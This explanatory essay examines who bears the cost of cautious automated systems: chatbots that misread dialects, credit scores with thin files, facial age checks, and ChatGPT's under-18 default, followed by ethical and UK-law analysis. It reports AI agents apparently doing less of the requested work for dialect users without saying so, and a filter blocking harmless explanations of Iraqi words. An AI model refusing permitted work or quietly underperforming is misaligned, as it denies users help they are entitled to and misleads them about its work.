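Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, through the company's mobile app. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, and used a program to rewrite them in five dialects by applying grammatical rules that linguists had documented. They also made versions that dropped capitals and punctuation or added typing errors, for a total of 720 prompts.

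The researchers recorded whether Rufus gave a wrong answer or an unsure one, meaning that it asked for more details or said it lacked the information. Unsure answers were significantly more common for prompts in Indian and Singaporean English than for prompts in standard American English. Wrong answers were more common for those two dialects and for African American English.

Much of the problem came from one feature of African American and Singaporean English, whose speakers may leave out "is", as in "This jacket machine washable?" When asked about a specific product, Rufus failed 25 times out of 36 (69 per cent) if the question had no "is", compared with 6 times out of 108 if it did. It typically ignored the question, searched for other products and gave a prompt, confident reply about those instead.

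The unsure replies are a form of caution, and some dialect speakers received more of them. Gemma, in contrast, asked for clarification least often after an instruction in Singlish. The tasks may explain the difference, since Gemma's prompts contained dialect only in a short, predictable instruction, while Rufus had to interpret a question in dialect.

The Rufus prompts are not natural dialect either. The program left some questions unchanged when converting them to Chicano English, and altered others so heavily for Appalachian English that the researchers had to regenerate them. Harvey and colleagues therefore treat their results as evidence of bias against text in these dialects, not against the people who speak them. The gap for the missing "is" is more convincing than the overall scores because it depends on one small, well-documented change.

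Dialect can also make answers worse on tasks harder than shopping. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, converted exam questions into African American English and gave both versions to seven models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 71.1 per cent in social science and from 80.4 to 68.7 per cent in the humanities, but only from 63.8 to 62.0 per cent on logic puzzles. All seven models also explained their answers in simpler language when the question was in dialect, without being asked to, though this may help some readers.

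A language model converted the questions, and native speakers rated the results about 8 out of 10 for realism. When Zhou and colleagues had the questions converted back, 93.7 per cent kept their meaning. Changes in meaning during conversion may therefore explain some of the lost accuracy, but probably not all of a 14-point drop.

As in low-resource languages, too little caution may therefore be a bigger problem for these speakers than too much.

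In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, Wu, Emami and colleagues (2026) collected 17,479 real tweets in the dialect, paired them with standard English versions, and tested whether six models preferred to continue a text in the dialect or in standard English. Even after a passage in African American English, the models favoured standard English, most of all where the dialect uses double negatives such as "ain't nobody". Someone who uses such a model to finish a message may find that the message no longer sounds like them. The test measured only which continuation the models preferred, not how often a chatbot would misunderstand a question.

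AI agents can fail in a less visible way. *Lost in the Request* (2026) found that email agents did worse on all three benchmarks when requests were in dialect. The researchers warn that ordinary safety measures may not distinguish a suitably cautious agent from one "quietly doing less of the requested work". However, they deliberately tested a worst case, adding as many dialect features to each request as the documented varieties allow.

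### Memory, and the reactions of real users

Most people don't start a chat by describing themselves, but a chatbot with memory may use personal details from earlier chats. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that ChatGPT always considers saved memories in later replies unless the user deletes them. ChatGPT can also save details without being asked. If someone mentions their religion while planning a meal, ChatGPT could save it and consider it in every later conversation.

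In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), researchers planted political views in ChatGPT's memory. It stored support for diversity programmes after one message, but a view on abortion only after eight. What ChatGPT stores about a person may therefore depend partly on chance.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues and Haq and Saldías both point out that memory makes the experiments with invented biographies more relevant. But a fact saved months ago, among many others, may influence a reply much less than a biography placed directly before the question. Researchers could test this with real accounts. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) asked people to switch on ChatGPT's memory and paste 13 set questions into their own accounts. The same method, using harmless questions that sound risky, could show whether people with different saved identities get different numbers of refusals.

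Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used records of real conversations to estimate how a refusal affects what users do next. The same model may refuse one request and answer another that is almost identical, so Kireyev compared what users did after each. For about half of the models with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to keep using the chatbot. The other models showed no clear effect.

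Continuing after a refusal isn't always a good sign. For one model, users appeared more likely to continue after a refusal, and Kireyev traced this to persistent people who kept retrying the same request. Someone with no other source of help may do the same, so a group that depends heavily on a chatbot could lose a lot of time without ever leaving.

Researchers could test this directly by comparing dialect speakers with other users in the same records. They would first need a more reliable way to recognise dialect than the classifier used for the corpus counts.

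## Who is turned away by credit scores and age checks?

Users can often reword a harmless question that a chatbot refuses, but they have no similar way around a credit score or an age check based on their face. A lender that doubts an applicant declines the loan, and a website that doubts a user's age withholds its adult version until the user provides proof. In US mortgage lending, less reliable scores may account for about half of the gap in approval rates between minority and other applicants. Age checks mainly burden young adults of every background. The best-documented problem for some ethnic groups is that the software more often mistakes children for adults.

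### How much a credit score reveals

A credit score ranks people by how likely they are to fall behind on their debts, using records of their earlier borrowing. Someone with few such records has a thin file. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, measured how well a common US score, VantageScore 3.0, worked for different groups of mortgage applicants. They linked the credit records of 50 million people to property records and marketing data, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to an ethnic minority.

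A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on another debt (a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan) within two years of applying. They then calculated how often the credit score ranked someone who kept up with payments above someone who did not, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Accuracy on this measure was 7 per cent lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest.

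Thin credit files are one reason scores are less accurate for minority applicants. Accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two credit accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before or never had a mortgage. Together, differences like these in credit files explained about half of the accuracy gap.

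The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. Blattner and Nelson suggest that minority and low-income borrowers have less stable incomes, so a first default depends more on what happens after they apply. If so, part of the lender's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that a fuller credit file would not remove it.

### Why a better model does not close the gap

Blattner and Nelson also trained their own models on about 365,000 applicants, using up to 219 facts about each. They tried fitting a separate model to each group, and then giving the groups equal weight in training. Neither approach noticeably reduced the difference in accuracy.

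Minority applicants made up 23 per cent of the training sample, so the models were trained on tens of thousands of their files. But those files held too little information about each applicant, and collecting more would help little if the new files were just as thin.

Blattner and Nelson added data on payday loans, which the main credit bureaus often miss, but the gap stayed the same. Earlier research had found that people who take payday loans also tend to be behind on their ordinary debts, so these records may add little. Other records, such as rent payments or bank balances, could be more informative.

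Rejection can also keep a credit file thin. Someone who cannot get a mortgage has no mortgage payments on record, which makes the next score less reliable. The clinic described earlier faced a similar loop with its newer treatment.

### What equally reliable scores would change

Blattner and Nelson estimated the harm caused by the noise by modeling a lender that combines the score with its other information and gives less weight to less reliable information, as in the earlier example of noisy test scores. The lender makes no extra deduction for uncertainty, so the results do not depend on risk aversion.

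The model required an estimate of the default risk of applicants who only just get a loan. US regulators periodically examine whether banks serve low-income neighbourhoods, and shortly before an examination, banks lend there to more people who would otherwise have narrowly missed out. If these borrowers default much more often than the average borrower, the lender must be good at telling risky applicants from safe ones. About 6.9 per cent of the minority borrowers in this group defaulted, compared with 6.3 per cent of the others, so lenders don't seem to have held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

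Blattner and Nelson used a model to estimate that the random error in credit scores was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. About 35 per cent of minority applicants got a mortgage, compared with over 50 per cent of other applicants. When Blattner and Nelson made the scores equally precise in the model, without changing anyone's true risk, minority approvals rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half of the gap. Nearly half of that increase came from correcting mistaken rejections.

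For low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points. More precise scores also led the lender to reject risky applicants it would otherwise have approved. The 0.8-point estimate is less certain because the examinations had a weaker measurable effect on lending to this group.

The simulation shows the harm the noise does, but it doesn't show that any available data could remove the noise. It does suggest that looking beyond the score helps, because the gap between groups in mistaken rejections grew when the simulated lender used the score alone.

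### How a safety margin works in an age check

Challenge 25, described at the start, sets its cut-off seven years above the legal age of 18 to allow for errors in estimating age. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), which reports on an Australian trial, describes a version with three outcomes. A service for adults admits people who appear to be 21 or older, rejects those who appear to be under 15, and asks everyone else for more evidence.

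Suppose the estimates are right on average for two groups, but their errors have a standard deviation of 3 years in group A and 5 years in group B. If the errors follow a bell curve, Challenge 25 will stop the following shares of people.

| True age | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 99.6% | 94.5% |
| 22 | 84% | 73% |
| 30 | 5% | 16% |

Larger errors in estimating age stop more 30-year-olds and let more children through, so group B is worse off than group A in both respects. But larger errors stop fewer 22-year-olds, because the check overestimates more of their ages by enough to let them pass. Group B's youngest adults therefore have less trouble than group A's.

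The burden on group B grows if the operator sets the margin to protect children in both groups equally well. To let through no more than 1 per cent of 17-year-olds in each group, the cut-off would have to be 24.0 for group A and 28.6 for group B. The check would then stop 2 per cent of 30-year-olds in group A and 39 per cent in group B. Using group B's cut-off for everybody would make treatment more equal, but only because it would also stop 32 per cent of group A's 30-year-olds.

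*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), shows this trade-off in real software. The table uses its August 2025 figures for one of the more accurate programs, made by Regula. The figures for adults weight every age from 18 to 71 equally. The last column shows how many adults the rule would stop if every estimate were exactly right.

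| Cut-off | Children let through | Adults stopped | Adults stopped with perfect estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.1% | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.3% | 12.6% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 25.5% | 24.1% |

Software that estimated age perfectly would stop about as many adults, because Challenge 25 requires proof of age from every 18- to 24-year-old. With a program this accurate, most of the burden comes from the margin between 18 and 25, not from errors, and it falls on people because they are young.

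The software can also misjudge the same person's age repeatedly because of how they look. Hanaoka and colleagues ran age estimators on 1,991 photographs of the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself every day since 2000. The programs almost always overestimated his age, often by about five years. That would help an adult pass, but someone whose age the software consistently underestimates may fail repeated checks, and a new photograph is unlikely to help.

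### Whose age the software gets wrong

Hanaoka and colleagues compare people by sex and by region of birth, which they use as a stand-in for ethnicity. They do not try to measure skin tone from the photographs. The table shows the percentage of 17-year-olds whom four programs judged to be 25 or older.

| Born in | Sex | Regula | Cognitec | Yoti | Neurotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Africa | female | 7 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
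| | male | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12 |
| East Asia | female | 1.3 | 1.5 | 12 | 26 |
| | male | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 37 |
| Eastern Europe | female | 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 14 |
| | male | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 6 |

Among 14- to 17-year-olds, 30 of the 33 programs tested let through a larger share of girls than boys. Differences by region were less consistent. Regula's and Cognitec's programs made the most mistakes about East African girls, while Neurotechnology's made the most about East Asian boys. A website's choice of supplier can therefore determine which group the check misjudges most often.

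These mistakes are failures of caution because they let children through, and they don't show how often the software stops adults from the same groups. A group's higher false pass rate could mean either that the program makes the whole group look older, in which case adults in the group will pass more easily, or that its estimates for the group are more scattered, in which case it will also stop more of the group's 30-year-olds.

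Photo quality also affects the accuracy of age estimates. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's latest program in the evaluation was off by an average of 3.3 years on photographs from immigration offices and 4.3 years on webcam pictures taken at the border. People at home with an old phone or poor lighting may also get less accurate estimates.

Newer age-estimation software appears to work more evenly across demographic groups. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that average errors and differences between groups were falling among the latest programs in NIST's May 2026 update.

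### Disputed results from Australia

The Australian trial tested software from 13 companies, mostly on school pupils. With a cut-off at 16, programs from six suppliers wrongly rejected 14 per cent of 16-year-olds and 9 per cent of 17-year-olds, and accepted 73 per cent of 15-year-olds. These figures leave out two suppliers whose programs did consistently badly. The Age Check Certification Scheme concluded that a service would need to set its cut-off at about 19 to be reliable, which would send many eligible teenagers to a second check.

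The trial's findings on ethnicity are harder to interpret. According to the summary in the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A*, the systems worked about equally well across demographic groups, including Indigenous Australians. But the detailed volume says that training data contain too few Indigenous Australians. It reports no statistically significant evidence that the software worked worse for them, but also says the samples were too small, so the result cannot rule out a large difference.

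The trial found no significant disparity between skin tones, using a scale with six categories. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian newspaper analysed the trial's data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or South-East Asian background. The software was more likely both to pass children from these groups as old enough and to reject people from these groups who were old enough. Both findings could be correct, because people of different ancestry can have the same skin tone.

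The trial's standard of fairness also allows large gaps between groups. The trial used the four-fifths rule, which US regulators developed for employment decisions and which tolerates a disparity of up to 20 per cent. Suppose a check correctly passes 98 per cent of adults in one group and 80 per cent in another. If an auditor compared pass rates, the check would meet the standard, because the second rate is just over four-fifths of the first. But it would wrongly stop 20 per cent of adults in the second group, ten times the rate in the first.

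Better evidence will require more photographs of people whose ages are known. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026) identified access to training and testing data as the main problem it needed to examine.

### ChatGPT's age prediction

A service can also estimate age without a photograph. OpenAI began introducing age prediction for consumer ChatGPT accounts in January 2026, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the system uses signals such as the times of day a user is active, the account's age and the age the user gave at sign-up. If the system classifies a user as a minor, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual role play, depictions of self-harm and some other content.

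When OpenAI is unsure whether a user is an adult, its policy is to "play it safe and default to the under-18 experience", according to its *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*. In a statement on the Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities* page, the company says that it also does this when its information about a user is incomplete. An adult may therefore get the restricted version because OpenAI has too little information about them, much as a borrower with little credit history may be refused a loan. New and occasional users seem most likely to be affected.

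The restriction is milder than losing access, since ChatGPT still answers most ordinary questions. But an adult who writes crime fiction, or wants to discuss their own history of self-harm, could lose important help.

A misclassified adult can appeal by sending an identity document or a selfie to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. Once an adult verifies their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account.

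A selfie saves people from finding a document, but it may replace one estimate of age with another. A 19-year-old who seems younger from their typing may also look younger. The selfie is more likely to correct the mistake for a 40-year-old with unusual habits, because the face provides information that the usage pattern did not.

To work out who is disadvantaged by OpenAI's default, researchers would need to know what share of adults it restricts in each age group, country and language, and how many of them appeal successfully. The same breakdown would help them study filters that block requests or send them to a weaker model, such as the one that apparently stopped Claude Fable 5 from explaining everyday Iraqi words.

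### Appeals that need documents

Age estimation can help people who have no identity documents, because those who clearly look old enough don't have to show any. The Australian trial's report lists First Nations people, recent migrants and younger users as less likely to hold official identification. But many people still have to show documents because their estimated age falls within a safety margin. Young adults are the most likely to fall within it, and First Nations people are among those for whom the software has the least training data.

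In the invented example below, adults in group B are twice as likely as those in group A to fail the first check, and ten times as likely to be unable to prove their age afterwards. The two disadvantages multiply, so adults in group B are 20 times as likely to be turned away.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Adults whom the first check stops | 5% | 10% |
| Share of them who cannot prove their age | 2% | 20% |
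| Adults who remain shut out | 0.1% | 2% |

Group B's adults are 20 times as likely to remain shut out. An audit of the software alone would find only the twofold difference.

Some people face an age check because they have no documents. The UK Home Office has tested facial age estimation for young asylum seekers. Newswav's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* describes a leaked internal report from April 2025, which put the average error for girls from Sub-Saharan Africa at 4.6 years. An overestimate of that size would make a 14-year-old look like an adult. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism group, examined the leaked report and NIST's data on Cognitec's software. It found that the disparities in accuracy particularly affected groups that make up a large share of asylum seekers facing age assessments.

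When the age of a girl seeking asylum is in doubt, the safe default is to treat her as a child, as ChatGPT does when it is unsure of a user's age. An adult website that overestimates a girl's age gives her access to too much, but an asylum system that makes the same mistake may deny her the protection it owes to children. She may also have no passport to prove her age.

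## Is it fair, or lawful, to put the cost of caution on unfamiliar users?

An asylum system that treats a girl of doubtful age as a child does so because sending a child away would be a worse mistake than treating an adult as a child. Every cautious system relies on a comparison of this kind, but the people who make it rarely bear the burden of the caution. Most of the moral arguments allow unfamiliar users to bear more of that burden in some cases, depending largely on whom the caution protects, how bad the fallback is and whether the developer could have avoided the uncertainty. Similar questions matter in UK discrimination law, but only where the burden is connected with a characteristic such as race or sex.

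### A threshold contains a moral judgement

A company's threshold may not be a neutral technical setting, even though it applies to everyone alike. The philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason to think so in a 1953 argument about science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

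A lender faces the same problem. Suppose a default costs it £9,000 and a repaid loan earns it £1,000. It can expect to profit only if the probability of repayment is above 9,000 / (9,000 + 1,000), or 90 per cent. This calculation leaves out the applicant's losses, which might be £2,000 from a wrongful rejection or £3,000 from a default.

| Losses that count | Cost of a default | Cost of rejecting someone who would repay | Threshold |
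|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's | £9,000 | £1,000 | 90% |
| Also the applicant's from wrongful rejection | £9,000 | £3,000 | 75% |
| Also the applicant's from default | £12,000 | £3,000 | 80% |

An applicant with an 85 per cent chance of repaying fails under the first rule but passes under the other two on the same evidence.

Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. An AI system can similarly give staff a probability instead of a verdict. But Rudner had already pointed out that anyone who reports a probability accepts that it is correct, and they may be wrong about that too.

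In 2000 the philosopher Heather Douglas argued that such judgements also enter earlier, when researchers choose methods and interpret evidence. Her examples included studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which pathologists disagreed about which liver slides showed tumours. However a researcher classifies the borderline slides, one kind of error becomes more likely. Developers make similar choices when they label borderline comments as toxic or choose a measure of confidence. In the tests on bird photographs described earlier, changing that measure alone greatly changed how many answers the least-served group received.

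So someone must be accountable for a threshold, even if it is the same for everybody. Unequal results aren't always unfair, though, because a threshold set with proper weight given to everyone's losses may still lead the system to withhold more answers from one group than another.

### Caution can protect the people it burdens

Some users have good reason to want more caution than others. In the medical benchmark described earlier, chatbots gave poor answers far more often in Zulu than in English. A chatbot that declined medical questions equally often in both languages would either withhold many good English answers or give many bad Zulu ones. If a bad answer could lead someone to take the wrong dose of a medicine, Zulu speakers may be better off with a higher refusal rate.

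The strength of this defence depends on what the system withholds. In Yao and colleagues' comparison of languages, a threshold of 0.9 would have sent 64 per cent of the Swahili requests to a person, and the model had been right about half of those. Sending them all therefore helps Swahili speakers only if waiting does them less than about half as much harm as a wrong answer. That may be true of a bank transfer, but it is very unlikely to be true of a request for the time.

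The defence also assumes that the system can judge the user's interests better than the user can. Someone who can't reach a doctor may prefer a doubtful answer to none, as long as the chatbot makes clear how doubtful the answer is.

In other cases, caution protects third parties. An adult who has to show a passport to enter a website gains nothing from the check, which exists to protect children. Most people would accept a small burden for that, but each further step in caution can add a larger burden than the last. The table applies the figures given earlier for Regula's age-estimation software to a website that ten adults try to enter for every child.

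| Rise in the cut-off | Extra children kept out, per 1,000 | Extra adults stopped, per 10,000 | Extra adults stopped for each extra child kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 22 to 25 | 18 | 570 | about 30 |
| From 25 to 28 | 2 | 640 | about 300 |

Someone who thinks keeping one child out is worth 30 passport checks may reasonably doubt that it is worth 300. Protecting children therefore justifies some margin, but not every margin an operator might choose.

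### When some people gain and others pay

The adults at the website could object that they bear a burden for somebody else's safety. Philosophers who study the ethics of risk have found it hard to say when this is acceptable. If everyone had a right never to be exposed to risk, nobody could drive a car or do much else, a difficulty known as the problem of paralysis. The obvious alternative is to allow any risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms, but that can leave a few people with most of the harm. It would allow a rule that saves 10,000 people a minute each and makes 100 people wait an hour, because the rule saves 10,000 minutes in total and loses 6,000.

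The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson takes a position between these extremes. He proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also benefits from being able to drive.

Age checks do fairly well by this standard. They are meant to protect people until they turn 18, and Challenge 25 then inconveniences those same people until they turn 25, so almost everyone has both the benefit and the burden over a lifetime. The checks work less well for adults without documents, who may bear a far greater burden than others for the same protection.

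Language is different, because people rarely change theirs. If a helpline always sends Swahili speakers to a slower queue, the same people wait year after year. Even if slow service is better for them than none, which may satisfy the part of Hansson's condition about advantage, an arrangement can benefit everyone and still share its benefits inequitably.

Another limit is the capacity to repair mistakes. According to *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, it is wrong to impose a risk of reparable harm that exceeds what could realistically be repaired. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 appeals a month, but its age prediction wrongly restricts 20,000 adults. Each restriction is easy to reverse on appeal, but the service cannot reverse them all quickly. On this principle, it should restrict fewer people or hire more staff to handle appeals.

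The same principle can support caution. A patient who waits a day for a radiologist is usually harmed less than one who has the wrong operation. But a wait long enough for a tumour to spread may do irreparable harm.

### What a decision maker owes to the exceptions

These arguments weigh one group's costs against another's, whereas Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, start from the individual. Any rule that a model learns from data will suit some people badly, through no fault of their own. Nobody can list these people in advance, so a decision maker can't correct the rule for them. Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision maker should not presume that a rule suits someone because it is accurate on average. The decision maker may harm that person only after taking care to rule out that they are an exception, and more serious harm requires more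 care.

Their precedent is a 1976 case in which the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences because a court must consider an offender's character and record before sentencing them to death.

Cen and Raghavan think thin representation is only one of the ways exceptions arise. A model may be too simple to capture a complicated pattern, people may use it in a country with different conditions, or it may lack relevant information. For example, a computer science department that looks only at applicants' degree subjects and grades will overlook someone who studied history and then worked as a programmer. People in large, well-documented groups can therefore be exceptions too.

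One way to take more care is to use more information about each person, which Cen and Raghavan call individualisation. It has limits. Suppose a model predicts how a patient will do by looking up similar patients among 8,000 records. If it compares three yes-or-no characteristics, and all combinations are equally common, it will find about 1,000 matches. If it compares ten, it will find about eight. Those eight will be closer matches, but the prediction may be less certain because there are so few.

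More information also cannot remove randomness. Cen and Raghavan imagine a court that must decide whether to imprison a newborn for life, based on a prediction of whether the child will ever commit murder. Even a model with every fact available at birth could not justify imprisoning the child, because too much of the child's life is still undetermined. Cen and Raghavan say that when a harmful decision is too uncertain, the decision maker should choose the less harmful option.

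This rule is also cautious, but it protects the person whom the decision affects. Many of the systems described so far protect the operator or other people instead. Under Cen and Raghavan's proposal, a lender that rejects applicants because it is unsure about them would have to justify making them bear the consequences of its doubt.

The proposal would let a loan applicant challenge how the lender made its decision, but it would not guarantee a loan. The applicant would first have to show that the lender had not properly considered the possible harm, the applicant's circumstances or the uncertainty. The lender could answer that doing better would take significant resources or disproportionately harm other people. The applicant could then suggest a better procedure without those problems. Similarly, a website could defend its age check by arguing that changing it would disproportionately harm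 children, and a 22-year-old could reply that a less intrusive proof of age would protect children just as well.

Applicants would not need to prove that the decision was wrong, which rejected borrowers usually cannot do. Cen and Raghavan point out that a judge who sentenced people by coin toss would sometimes reach the right result but would still treat every defendant unacceptably.

Their framework does not specify how to measure harm or, to return to Rudner's question, how much certainty is enough. If a loan might either save an applicant's home or ruin them, nobody can follow the rule "choose the less harmful option" without first estimating both outcomes.

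### When every system turns away the same person

A lender's mistaken rejection matters less if the next lender approves the applicant. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) discusses what happens when many decisions go against the same people, which the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman call "systemic exclusion".

Creel and Hellman concede that a lender doesn't wrong a good applicant merely by turning them down for an arbitrary reason, although a rejection because of race would wrong them. The lender may be acting against its own interests, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. For Creel and Hellman, the moral problem arises when one system, with one set of arbitrary criteria, replaces thousands of separate decision makers and shuts the same person out of most of the loans or jobs on offer.

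Suppose each of ten lenders wrongly rejects 20 per cent of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a good applicant is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and threshold, it is one in five. An audit of any single lender would give the same result in both cases. A check for equal rejection rates between groups could also miss the problem, since lenders that share a model can reject equal shares of men and women while all rejecting the same people.

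Such exclusion can lead to more exclusion, just as rejections keep a credit file thin. Cen and Raghavan warn that if many welfare agencies wrongly deny the same people benefits, later models will learn from those decisions.

Creel and Hellman favour making decisions less uniform, for instance by adding some randomness. That is a reason to hand doubtful cases to people rather than reject them automatically, because two loan officers may disagree about an applicant whom a shared model would always turn down. The handovers could still be uniform, though. Someone whose records led every model to hand over the case would get a fresh judgement each time, but would always have to wait for it.

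### Equality by serving everyone worse

A company could equalise the burden by increasing it for the users it serves best. In the language comparison, it could withhold English answers at random until coverage fell from 59 per cent to 36 per cent, the same as for Swahili. Another 23 of every 100 English requests would go to a person, and Swahili speakers would be no better off. If the same staff handled both languages, Swahili speakers would wait longer.

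Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, Thomsen applies it to three common standards of fairness, which require that groups receive favourable classifications at the same rate, that the system be equally accurate for each group, and that the ratio of false positives to false negatives be the same for each group. A developer can meet any of these standards by making outcomes worse for the better-served group. Thomsen argues that algorithmic indirect discrimination is bad because it harms people, and that the harm depends partly on how vulnerable they are. By that reasoning, equal refusal rates could still be unjust if one group can turn to doctors and advice centres and the other has only the chatbot.

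*Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) gives one of several replies. It challenges a principle that some people think underlies the objection, roughly that nothing can be worse unless it is worse for somebody. Without that principle, an egalitarian can say that the levelled-down service is better in one respect, because it is more equal, but still worse overall. This defends the value of equality, but it gives the company no reason to withhold the English answers.

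O'Neill, in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, argues that the objection is persuasive partly because people misunderstand egalitarianism, and that the case for equality depends on the specific ways inequality can be bad. Sometimes one person's advantage directly harms another. If two families want the same house and only one gets an instant mortgage decision, that family will probably buy it. Slowing that decision would help the other family. But when two people ask a chatbot about the weather, a faster answer for one does not harm the other.

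Another reply is that a decision maker has a duty to treat the people it judges equally, whatever the effect on their overall welfare. On this view, a public agency may have to refuse a convenient system that works well for only some citizens, much as it could not offer a right of appeal to only some of them. This argument is more persuasive for courts and welfare offices than for a shopping assistant.

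The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes comparative from non-comparative views of fairness. A Swahili speaker might make the comparative complaint that English speakers get better service, or the non-comparative complaint that the service falls below what anyone is entitled to. Making the service worse for English speakers can answer only the comparative complaint, because the other would stand even if both groups were treated equally badly.

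Levelling up answers both. A company could promise, for example, to answer at least half of the requests in each language automatically, with no more than 5 per cent of those answers wrong. These standards direct effort towards the group that falls short. But they permit inequality above the minimum, which a strict egalitarian would object to.

### Who is responsible for the uncertainty?

If a company has to improve its service, it matters how much of the uncertainty it could have prevented. Holli Sargeant and Måns Magnusson argue that uncertainty from estimation and modelling is the legal responsibility of whoever built the model, whereas aleatoric uncertainty is a real, general risk. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) quotes this view. It is appealing because a developer that chose to collect 10,000 records from one group and 100 from another can hardly blame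 the second group for the poor estimates, but no developer can know who will lose a job next year.

In practice, whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on what data are available. If two borrowers have identical credit files but only one defaults, the difference may look like chance. A lender who could also see their rent payments might be able to predict part of that difference.

Reducing this uncertainty also costs money, and each additional record reduces it by less. In the earlier example of a group with 100 borrowers on file, the lender's estimate of their repayment rate had a standard error of 4 percentage points. Adding 900 records would reduce it to about 1.3 points, and halving that would take another 3,000. It seems reasonable to blame a large bank for not collecting the first 900 records, but much less reasonable to blame it for not collecting the next 3,000.

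Sometimes the missing data do not exist, or belong to somebody else. A lender cannot create a credit history for a person who has never borrowed, and a chatbot developer cannot download text that nobody has written. Collecting more data can also burden the people it is meant to help. An age check that requires a passport leaves less uncertainty than one that estimates a user's age, but users may reasonably prefer the estimate.

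Even when nobody could have reduced the uncertainty, someone still chose what the system does when it is uncertain. A lender may be blameless for not knowing whether an applicant will repay, but it decides whether to reject the application, offer a smaller loan or ask for more evidence. Knowing where the uncertainty came from helps in deciding who should pay for better data, but it helps much less in deciding who should bear the burden while the uncertainty lasts.

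### Discrimination law in the United Kingdom

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination connected with particular characteristics, including race, sex, disability, religion, sexual orientation and, for adults who use services, age. UK law doesn't forbid unfairness in general, and being rare in the training data is not a protected characteristic. A borrower with little credit history on file because she has just arrived from abroad would have to connect her treatment with a characteristic that is protected, such as her national origin.

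Sargeant and colleagues examine how the Act would apply to a bank and a social media company whose staff make decisions with the help of a model. The companies could hide uncertain predictions from staff (selective abstention) or display them with a warning that gives the confidence score (selective friction).

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic or a close substitute for it, even with a good motive. Sargeant and colleagues give the example of old lending records that make a model less certain about women. If low confidence were in effect a substitute for sex, sending women's applications through a slower process could be direct discrimination, since delay and extra scrutiny can count as less favourable treatment.

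That would be hard to prove. UK courts have traditionally required the substitute to match the characteristic exactly, although they have shown some flexibility. Low confidence rarely comes close. In the language comparison, for example, many Swahili requests passed the threshold and many English ones failed. Sargeant and colleagues accept that indirect discrimination will probably be easier to prove.

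Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it. A confidence threshold is a rule that applies to everyone. In the credit case, the disadvantage might be that applicants from an ethnic minority wait longer and depend more on the judgement of individual loan officers. A claimant would need evidence about the particular bank, not just general research showing that models are less certain about minorities.

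In the content-moderation case, posts by gay or ethnic-minority creators might disappear more often until a moderator checks them, so the creators lose readers and sometimes income. But a moderator who understands the community may keep a post that the model would have removed. Sargeant and colleagues therefore treat the effect of human review as a question of fact in each case.

The company can defend itself by showing that its rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as more accurate decisions. To be proportionate, the rule's benefits must outweigh the disadvantage it causes, and there must be no less discriminatory alternative. Suppose that hiding uncertain predictions prevents 20 wrong decisions per 1,000 applications, while showing them with a warning prevents 18. Suppose also that hiding them makes Black applicants wait an extra week far more often than white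 applicants. A court might well decide that preventing two more errors per 1,000 applications does not justify the extra delay.

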